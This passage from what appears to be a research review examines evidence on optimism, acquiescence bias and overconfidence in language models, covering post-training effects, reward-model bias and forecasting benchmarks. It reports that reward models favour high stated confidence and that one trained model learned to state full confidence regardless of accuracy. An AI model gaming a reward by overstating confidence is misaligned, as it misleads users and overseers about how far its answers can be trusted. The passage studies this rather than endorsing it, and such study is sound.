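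Models may not have picked up the excess over 100% from people. Support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment, predicts that people's estimates for an outcome and its opposite will add up to about 100%, and that totals will exceed 100% only when people judge three or more alternatives one at a time. But *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports that models break other rules of probability in human-like ways, so the resemblance to people depends on which rule researchers test.

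Small changes in presentation can create or remove the discrepancy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about events based on stock returns and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. Adding irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times as large. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), a Gemma model judged an event and its opposite in a single prompt, after reasoning about them. Its two answers nearly always added up to 100%, but they were still inaccurate, with a mean squared error of 0.07, equivalent to a typical miss of about 26 points. A benchmark that put both questions in one prompt would probably show almost no Skew, even if the models were optimistic.

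Acquiescence bias in written percentages also differs from a general habit of saying yes. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then as a yes-or-no question about one of them. In English, GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times out of 3,394 when it saw both, but said "yes" to it only 1,249 times when asked about it alone. The other four models also endorsed it less often in the yes-or-no form.

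Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", because "no" was also common when the question became "Do you disagree?". But the counts better fit a tendency to reject the option named in the question. GPT-4o answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" 1,476 times, while its choices between the two options implied 2,129. In both wordings, it rejected the named option more often than those choices implied. A preference for the first option might explain part of this difference, since the named option always came first in the two-way choice. On either reading, models that answer in one word don't show the human tendency to agree. The low internal probabilities that Li and colleagues found also suggest this.

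### Warnings, recommendations and languages

The other OptimismBench experiments should be read with the same caution. In one, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, which they interpreted as removing about a third of its Skew of +10.0. But a model that corrected for optimism would lower its estimates for success and raise its estimates for failure, so Skew would not change. Comparing the drop with Skew is also doubtful, because the average must come from a different set of answers. If 49.5 were the average over both halves of the pairs, Skew would be −1.

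In another experiment, seven models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. For six of them, the two ratings added up to less than 100, with skews from −13.2 for GLM-4.5-Air to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B. Llama's ratings added up to only about 30, so it recommended neither option strongly. Cho and Koshiyama call this pattern caution, but a cautious adviser would rate the action low and the safer alternative high, and those ratings could still add up to 100.

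When the same models rated how significant a scenario's opportunities and risks were, Skew ranged from +16.2 to +42.3. That isn't a sign of optimism either, because a decision can involve both a large opportunity and a large risk, and the two ratings don't have to add up to 100.

Language made little difference to Skew. In a comparison of 17 models and six languages, the typical spread in Skew was 7.2 points between models in the same language and 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Averaged across models, Skew ranged from +6.5 in Korean to +8.1 in Russian. This is weak evidence on whether models absorb a language's positivity, because optimism could differ between languages without changing Skew.

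People are most optimistic about themselves, so Cho and Koshiyama also told models that the scenario concerned "you" or a close friend instead of a stranger. In the two models they tested, this changed the result by less than two points. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test closer to the one used on people, in which a model estimates how likely a good or bad situation is for an abstract subject and then for itself. But many of the classic questions have no sensible answer for a language model, because it can't catch a cold or buy a house.

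### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama's most useful experiment for tracing causes compares base models with the assistants developers made from them. The two models in each pair have the same architecture and initial training on text, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew after post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
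| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's developers rewarded helpfulness more and Qwen's rewarded truthfulness more, but they did not test this. Models in a family share much of their training recipe, so five matching results are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

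The experiment shows that post-training can change the size of a model's paired estimates, sometimes greatly. It doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that post-training sets the sign of the bias in each family. After post-training, one of the five Qwen models had a clearly positive Skew, two had a strongly negative Skew, and two had a Skew near zero. Two larger Qwen assistants in the main test scored +9.6 and +11.2.

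It also doesn't show that post-training makes models more or less optimistic, because the paper gives no separate figures for good and bad outcomes in these pairs. The base version of Llama-3.2-1B gave answers that added up to about 66 on average, while the assistant version's added up to about 107. The base model might have been pessimistic, or it might have given low numbers regardless of the question. Some base models also had trouble answering in the required format. Only about 60% of the answers from the two Llama-3.1 base models were usable, and only 11% of the answers from Mistral's base model.

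Six of the base models had positive scores and five had negative scores, across a range of almost 50 points. The scores should have been similar if every base model had learned the same bias from human writing. The spread is evidence against a common tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question names, but it doesn't show whether base models are too optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama have released all the responses, so other researchers could calculate the combined estimate of good outcomes for each pair and check whether it was higher before or after post-training.

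### Changing only the stakes

Researchers can avoid the problems of paired questions by asking a single question and changing who gains from the answer. *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) used this method to study wishful thinking, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. Its scenarios involved drawing balls from an urn, a hurricane, a football match and a match of Quidditch, the game from the Harry Potter books. Each prompt gave a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, said to come from computer simulations, and then asked the model how likely the outcome was, so an unbiased model would repeat the number.

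In the first experiment, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answered with no role, while imagining themselves in the situation, or as a named character. In the role-play, the outcome ranged from highly undesirable to highly desirable. Yongsatianchot and Marsella found a clear pattern of wishful thinking in only two cases, both about sport and both when the model was playing a character. When told that the chance of a football result was 50%, Sonnet 3.7 averaged 66.5% if its character badly wanted the result and 40.0% if the character dreaded it. For Quidditch, DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33.0% when the stated chance was 50%, and 82.5% and 26% when it was 75%.

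Models showed no clear pattern when they were only asked to imagine being in the situation, or when the question was about an urn. People, by contrast, also show wishful thinking in abstract games of chance.

A second experiment used the urn to try to produce the bias in ten models, with a stated chance of 50%. Some prompts described the character as really hopeful and told the model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it. With these prompts, three models gave higher estimates for outcomes the character wanted and lower ones for outcomes it feared. Claude Opus 3 averaged 65.7% for wanted outcomes and 35.5% for feared ones. Three models, including Opus 3, also went above 50% when the character had nothing to gain or lose, so part of the effect came from the word "hopeful" rather than from the stakes.

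These results suggest that models have learned from human writing how a hopeful fan makes predictions, and can imitate one, without forecasting that way when acting as assistants. However, the test was easy to pass because every prompt gave the model the answer, and the OptimismBench control items show that models repeat a figure when the text contains one. The test would have missed wishful thinking that appears only when a model must judge for itself. Both experiments also used models from early 2025 or before.

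### Forecasts about people

In an older experiment without role-play, Liu and Kirshner (2024, *The Futures Too Bright*) found that GPT-4's forecasts about individual people were markedly too positive. The bias shrank when they presented the same data and task as a forecast about something other than a person. They attribute at least part of the bias to GPT-4's ability to build a positive story from the qualitative information in the prompt.

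Acquiescence bias alone would not explain a change that depends on whether the subject is a person. The result also differs somewhat from the best-known human pattern, in which people are most hopeful about themselves. GPT-4 may have learned to write kindly about people, either from human text or from post-training that rewarded a pleasant tone, but the experiment doesn't show which. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

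*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found a similar positive slant in a different task, in which models invent people for simulated surveys. The descriptions become more positive as the model adds detail. Words such as "proud" and "community" are common, and hardship is absent. The finding concerns tone, not probability, but it suggests how a forecast might become more optimistic if a model first describes someone's situation in its own words and then estimates how things will turn out.

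### Learning from good and bad results

A forecaster can also become too optimistic by giving good news more weight than bad. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024) tested Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, for this bias. The model made 96 visits to imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. On every visit, it saw the past results and chose a machine.

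The researchers couldn't observe what Claude expected from each machine, so they inferred it from its choices. They assumed that after each result, the expected payout moved some fraction of the way towards what the machine had just paid. This fraction is the learning rate, and they fitted one rate for results that were better than expected and another for results that were worse. The best-fitting rates were 0.87 and 0.10 respectively. At those rates, if Claude expected 25 cents, receiving 50 would raise its expectation to about 47 cents, while receiving nothing would lower it only to 22.5 cents.

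In two variations of the experiment, Claude did not always give good results more weight. When it also saw what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, it learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. Learning more from the chosen machine's good results and from the other machine's bad ones makes the choice look better, so the pattern resembles confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. When the results came from someone else's play, Claude gave good and bad results equal weight. People behave similarly in the same experiments.

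Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch on slot-machine games, rewarding them for winnings. The networks developed the same asymmetries without training on any text, so Claude's resemblance to people doesn't mean that it learned the habit from human text. They also earned more than either Claude or people, so favouring good results may be a sensible strategy in such games, perhaps because it stops a player from abandoning a good machine after an unlucky turn.

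*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments, one of which was the slot-machine task. It measured optimism bias as the difference between the two learning rates. Of the seven well-known models it discusses in most detail, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all but Google's text-bison showed a very strong bias.

Later work has cast doubt on that measure. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated an unbiased player that updated its beliefs as probability theory requires. After n results from a machine, the player's estimate moves 1/(n + 3) of the way towards the next result, whether that result is good or bad. The estimate therefore moves a third of the way towards the first result and a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. When Godara fitted the usual formula to this player's choices, the fit still showed a bias towards good results.

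The error arises because the formula keeps learning rates constant. An unbiased player switches machines less often as it gains experience, and a formula with constant rates can reproduce this only by making the player discount its losses. Godara's analysis covers games that show the results of both machines, and it compares the simulation with data from people. It therefore applies most directly to the version in which Claude saw both machines' results, but any model that seldom switches could be misread in the same way.

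Some models do tend to stay with one machine. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found that models playing a similar game with two equally good machines often settled on one because of the order in which the prompt listed them. When one machine was better, models rarely went back to check the other. The researchers fitted a formula to the models' choices and attributed this behavior to slow learning combined with almost always choosing whichever machine currently looked best. A model that plays this way could look optimistic without overestimating how good its machine is.

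Models sometimes give too much weight to evidence against their existing view. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared a model's response to advice with that of an ideal reasoner. When the model could not see its own earlier answer, advice against that answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

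The newest evidence on how models respond to good and bad news comes from medicine, and it appears at first to show pessimism. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models the records of intensive-care patients and asked how likely each patient was to need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. In one experiment, they showed Qwen3-8B its previous estimate and altered breathing measurements. Strong signs of worsening raised its estimate by an average of 45.2 points, while matched signs of improvement lowered it by 25.6.

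Part of this difference arises because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change in the estimate by the room available in that direction. After this adjustment, the model responded a little more to improvement than to worsening when the measurements changed slightly. For moderate and strong changes, it still responded more to worsening, by 6 and 16 percentage points of the available room. The difference might also be partly justified, if a sharp decline in breathing gives a doctor more information than an equally large recovery.

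But the question asked about the bad outcome, so signs of worsening also supported the outcome it named. A model with acquiescence bias, which gives extra weight to evidence for the named outcome, would produce the same numbers as a pessimistic one. Asking for the probability that the patient will stay off the ventilator would distinguish the two, because a pessimistic model would still react more to signs of worsening, while a model with acquiescence bias would react more to signs of improvement.

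## What post-training does to stated confidence

Large base models are mostly well calibrated on exam questions, and overconfidence appears after post-training. If models inherited this overconfidence from human text, base models should already have it, so the finding is good evidence that something other than human writing can make a model too sure of itself. However, confidence in an exam answer is narrower than a coding agent's estimate of its own work.

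### Before and after

Early language models were poorly calibrated even without post-training. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three of them, including GPT-2, on question-answering tasks and found that the probabilities the models assigned to their answers did not match how often those answers were right.

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better calibration in Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. On lettered multiple-choice questions, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, including logic questions that were hard for it. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

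OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training. The base version was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the post-trained version was significantly less calibrated. The two versions scored about equally on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried, so post-training had changed the probabilities the model assigned to answers more than it had changed the model's knowledge.

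A quick experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that this kind of damage to calibration can be easy to repair. They tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The model's calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on three tests. Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 95% into 76% and 60% into 54%. The model's probabilities still separated strong answers from weak ones, but they had become too extreme.

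Overconfidence also varies between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the exam answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time when it was about as confident.

### Why rewards make probabilities more extreme

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. In pretraining, a model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer B is right 70% of the time and answer A is right the other 30%. A model that gives B a probability of 90% and A 10% has an average penalty of 0.76. Giving B 70% would lower the penalty to 0.61, so training pulls the probability down towards the true frequency.

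A reward for correct answers pulls it somewhere else. A calibrated model that answers B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time will be right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If a model is rewarded for correct answers and B is correct 70% of the time, always answering B earns the highest average reward. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of B towards 100%, even though B is no more likely to be correct. This can happen even if nobody prefers confident answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency, in which a model trained for the highest average reward can put most of its probability on a single output.

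Training on human preferences has a similar effect. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call it preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the trained model typically favours it by more than 70 to 30. They argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, right or wrong.

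To improve calibration, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. Calibration error fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, and accuracy rose slightly. The error also fell for all four models on a science test not used in the fine-tuning. They chose these models because they were badly calibrated, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests.

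More intensive training on the same questions raised one model's accuracy from 62% to 83% but left its calibration error at 9.0%. Training a model only to reduce calibration error pushed it towards random guessing, with a calibration error near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

### Token probabilities are not stated probabilities

All these results concern token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that a language model produces a distribution over its vocabulary, not a probability that its output is valid. Asked who the first US president was, a model might split its probability among "George", "Washington" and "The", leaving each with a low probability even if the model would never name anyone else. Lettered options avoid this problem by reducing each answer to one token.

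When a base model writes "I am 90% sure", it has learned from pretraining how often people write that number in similar passages. The penalty that corrects the probability of "B" does not depend on whether claims made with 90% confidence come true 90% of the time. A model can therefore have calibrated token probabilities and still write uninformative percentages. The two can even err in opposite directions, as they did when Li and colleagues asked Qwen about statements and their negations.

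Good calibration on exams is also weak evidence of how well a model can judge its own work. Kadavath and colleagues found that even token probabilities became less reliable as the questions moved away from a fixed list of answers. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration, because the model was biased against choosing it. When a model judged whether its own answer was true, its probabilities were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be hard to judge because they lie near the limit of its ability to tell true answers from false ones.

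The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly too low on other tasks. When the researchers added arithmetic, story completion and Python programming to the training, its predictions for school maths problems became too high, so the direction of the error depended on the training tasks. Predicting success on a long programming job is even less like predicting success on an exam question, because one unnoticed mistake at any step can make the whole job fail.

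### Reward models prefer high confidence scores

Reward models could push stated confidence up directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of answers from RewardBench, a dataset that marks one answer in each pair as better. The researchers added a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low, and checked which answer the reward models scored higher.

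When two copies of the same answer differed only in the added confidence score, the reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the better answer had the low confidence score and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models gave the worse answer the higher reward much more often than they did without scores. This bias varied in strength between reward models and was weaker when the prompt contained no request for a confidence score.

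Leng and colleagues then tested whether the reward model's bias carries over to the language model. They started with a version of Llama3-8B that had been trained on example conversations but not on human preferences. One run used ordinary reinforcement learning, with prompts that never asked for confidence. Another kept the biased reward model but asked the model to state its confidence in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Two more runs used methods meant to correct the bias. The table gives the calibration error of the model's stated confidence, in percentage points, when it answered without showing its reasoning.

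| Test | Before | Ordinary training | Confidence requests added | Reward model retrained | Reward adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science exams | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
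| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

The paper says that ordinary training made calibration worse, but this model's calibration error fell on four of the six tests. In the run with confidence requests, the error rose on five of the six, which fits the theory better.

If nearly all the errors are overestimates, adding the model's accuracy to its calibration error gives its average stated confidence. By this calculation, stated confidence in the run with confidence requests averaged about 99% or more on every test. On school maths it averaged 100%, although only 10% of the answers were right. The model had in effect learned to write "10" as its confidence every time, which the reward model favoured.

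But the same calculation shows that the reward model did not create the overconfidence. Before any reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence on school maths already averaged about 98%, while it was right 12% of the time. It could have learned this overconfidence from its pretraining text or from the example conversations. The experiment can't distinguish between these sources because it did not include the base model.

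One repair retrains the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence for the better answer in a pair and low confidence for the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r for what remains, and then calculates

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5),

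with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 1. An answer worth 3 earns 4.6 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.4 if it states 0.1. An answer worth −1 earns −2.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.1. The model therefore gains by sounding sure of its better answers and unsure of its worse ones.

Both repairs reduced the error on all six tests compared with ordinary training and kept accuracy similar, but the error on school maths stayed above 80 points. The formula also doesn't reward calibration exactly, because a model gets the most reward by stating full confidence in any answer whose expected score is even slightly above average.

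### Guessing on right-or-wrong tests

A model can also learn to answer when it should abstain, without any human preference for confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3,

while abstaining scores zero. If a wrong answer costs one point, the expected score becomes

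0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4,

and abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points (the paper gives two, but its formula gives three), and the 30% guess loses 1.8 points on average.

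Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as simply right or wrong, including SWE-bench, in which a software patch either passes its tests or fails. Their case rests on this review and on the mathematics, not on a training experiment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a supporting experiment, in which giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during training substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

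Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for guessing, but not for overstating its confidence. If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, the model earns an expected 0.3 points whether it says it is 30% sure or certain, unless the grader treats the hedge as an abstention. Because this grading ignores the stated probability, it explains why training would not correct an inflated one, but not why it was inflated to begin with.

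### Training models to reason

Right-or-wrong rewards are now the standard way to train reasoning models, usually on maths problems and code that a program can check. Several papers from 2026 report that this training harms calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that models became overconfident in wrong answers. They argue that the changes to a model that raise its accuracy fundamentally conflict with those that reduce its calibration error. Their method trains accuracy and calibration separately, and it improved calibration while matching the accuracy of a standard method.

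*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) agrees that these models are systematically overconfident and that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration. But its own method, which trains the confidence estimate directly instead of through a number the model writes, improved accuracy and calibration together on both maths and code. Better training methods can apparently overcome whatever conflict exists between the two goals.

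The confidence values a model already favors can also limit what later training changes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that if stated confidence is concentrated in a narrow range, the model explores too few alternatives during training. If it always writes "10", for example, it never produces a "4" that could be rewarded.

The clearest evidence that rewards affect the direction of the error comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Some of its reward schemes were designed to favour overconfidence and others underconfidence, and the trained models tended to err in the direction their scheme favoured.

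These results don't establish whether reasoning training makes models more overconfident overall. Most of these papers introduce a remedy, so the researchers had a reason to study models that needed one. Reasoning training also makes more answers correct, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, letting the original Llama model work step by step raised its accuracy on school maths from 12% to 55% and roughly halved its calibration error. Its average stated confidence, calculated as before, stayed at about 98%. The model became less overconfident without getting any better at recognising its mistakes. Training could likewise reduce the average gap while making the model surer of the answers it still gets wrong.

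### Does the overconfidence still come from people?

Human text is a poor explanation for miscalibrated token probabilities on exam questions, because GPT-4 was well calibrated after learning from text and less so after post-training. The arithmetic of rewards explains how post-training can have this effect.

The explanation could still hold for forecasts, because pretraining calibrates a model to its text rather than to the world. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text in most of their analysis. That assumption is reasonable for exam questions, where the text usually contains the right answer, but less so for the chance that a venture succeeds. In the earlier example, a base model perfectly calibrated to the written accounts of ventures would overestimate success by 36 points. OptimismBench's results for base models don't show whether the explanation holds for forecasts, because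 its score doesn't measure optimism.

Defenders of the human explanation can also reply that preference data come from people. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the bias of reward models to human annotators, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. It cites earlier work for this claim but does not test it. The preference for a written "9" over a "2" probably comes less directly from annotators, because the data used to train reward models generally lack confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note. The reward models may have generalised from an assured tone. They may also have relied on associations learned from ordinary text, since a reward model usually starts out as a language model.

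The reply is plausible, but it changes the claim from one about optimism to one about confidence, since an annotator can prefer confident answers without being hopeful about anything. The remedy would also differ. Asking annotators to check answers before comparing them might change what they reward, while adding accounts of failed projects to the pretraining text would not. Training can also amplify annotators' preferences, because preference collapse can turn a modest majority preference into near certainty.

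People's preference for confident wording can't explain overconfidence that a model learns from right-or-wrong rewards. People write the tests, but a program that checks a sum or runs a patch gives no extra credit for sounding confident. If training against such a program makes a model surer of its wrong answers, the cause is that the reward measures whether an answer is correct and ignores how confident the model is.

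## Forecasts of real events and research results

OptimismBench could not show whether a model was too optimistic, because its students were invented and had no exam results to compare with the forecasts. Researchers can compare forecasts of real events with what happened. Models are often overconfident in these tests, but they don't consistently predict that the event in the question will happen. The main studies don't test whether the models' errors favour good outcomes.

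### Keeping the answers out of the test

A model trained on last year's news can "forecast" last year's election from memory. One way to prevent this is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench uses this method to compare AI systems with human forecasters, and Epoch AI notes that it removes the risk of the answers being in the training data.

A quicker way is to use questions that were settled after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Answers can still leak in if the model is given recent news. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tried to give models only news from before each question was posted, but found that some later articles had passed their date filter. They removed those articles, but other researchers may not notice the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims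 that models beat top forecasters when the evidence comes from settled questions, partly because many of the papers acknowledge leaks.

### Three errors that look alike

Comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy reveals overconfidence. Acquiescence bias, which here means answering "yes" too often, and optimism need separate checks because they can produce the same wrong forecasts. Researchers detect acquiescence bias by comparing the share of "yes" answers with the share of events that happened. To detect optimism, they would have to sort the questions by whether "yes" is good news.

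Forecasting questions tend to be about whether a dramatic event, such as a peace deal or a market crash, will happen. A model biased toward "yes" answers will look optimistic about the peace deal and pessimistic about the crash.

Karkar and Chopra give two examples of models moving towards the dramatic outcome when given news headlines. Without headlines, models correctly predicted that tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, and that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on June 13. With headlines about likely tariff rises and record share prices, they reversed both predictions. Most people would call higher tariffs bad news and higher share prices good news, so optimism cannot explain both mistakes.

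### Overconfident without leaning towards yes

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. The benchmark, KalshiBench, used questions that closed in October and November 2025, after every model's training cutoff. More than half were about sport, politics or entertainment. Each model answered yes or no and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. About 40% of the events happened.

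| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 32% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 24% |

All five models were overconfident, although the gap between Claude's confidence and its accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance in a sample of 300. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. All five predicted "yes" less often than the events happened, so acquiescence bias can't explain their overconfidence.

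Claude's forecasts were too extreme in both directions. Events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time, and events it gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time. Optimism could explain this pattern only if the events Claude rated likely were mostly good and the ones it rated unlikely were mostly bad, which Nel did not check.

Nel's headline figures make the models look worse, with expected calibration error ranging from 0.120 for Claude to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Most of these figures are probably inflated, because the models were supposed to give the probability of "yes", but every model except Claude often seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50. If it answered "no" and "95", the 95 was probably its confidence that the event wouldn't happen, but the scoring treated it as a 95% forecast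 that the event would happen. The overconfidence figures in the table avoid this problem because they count 5% and 95% as equally confident.

The same problem weakens Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration, which is based largely on GPT-5.2's score of 0.395. Qwen was slightly more overconfident on the safer measure, and Nel did not test any model both with and without extended reasoning.

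### Whether science will advance

In a much larger test, models differed sharply in how often they answered yes. *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026, drawn from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, prominent AI papers and AI leaderboards.

The researchers asked whether a result would be achieved by a given month, and the right answer was yes. They also asked versions of these questions with a detail changed, such as a higher benchmark score, and counted "no" as the right answer.

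| Model | Said yes to real advances | Said yes to altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 93.2% | 90.8% |

The two columns are nearly the same, so the models could barely distinguish the real advances from the altered ones. Four of the six models answered yes slightly more often to the altered versions. The researchers only checked that the original paper didn't support the altered versions, so some may have come true elsewhere. Still, the answers seem to depend far more on each model's tendency to answer yes or no than on the science.

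Scientific advances are usually good news, so this test can't distinguish acquiescence bias from optimism. But the results count against a strong optimism shared by all models, because Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions. Both had training cutoffs before 2024, so neither could have read about the advances.

All six models were overconfident. Their average confidence ranged from 56% to 76%, while their accuracy across both versions of the questions was between 45% and 52%. GPT-OSS was overconfident by 19 percentage points while mostly answering no, and Llama by 31 points while mostly answering yes.

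People could answer many of the questions. In a smaller test on 100 AI advances, people who saw the same evidence as GPT-4o answered 73.0% correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, they answered after the events, and although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised, they may have half-remembered others. GPT-4o was also an old model by then.

### When it will advance

Wu and colleagues also asked the models when each advance would happen. All six gave dates that were too late on average, with a median error of 4 months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. This looks like the reverse of the planning fallacy, but the choice of questions could produce much of the lateness.

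Wu and colleagues' test included only advances that had already happened, which can make good forecasts look too late. Suppose that 100 advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might give the midpoint, five years away, for each one. Two years later, about 20 have arrived, after one year on average. In a test of only those 20, the forecasts would be four years too late on average, even though they were as good as they could be.

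Questions about the future avoid this problem. For one such question, the models predicted when an AI system would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, given that the record in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. That suggests some real caution, but it is only one question about a fast-moving field.

The models' dates also contradicted some of their yes-or-no answers. DeepSeek R1 predicted with 70% confidence that an AI model would reach a set of benchmark scores by August 2025. When asked for the date, it predicted July 2026, again with 70% confidence, so how optimistic it appeared about the same advance depended on the form of the question.

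### Judging research proposals

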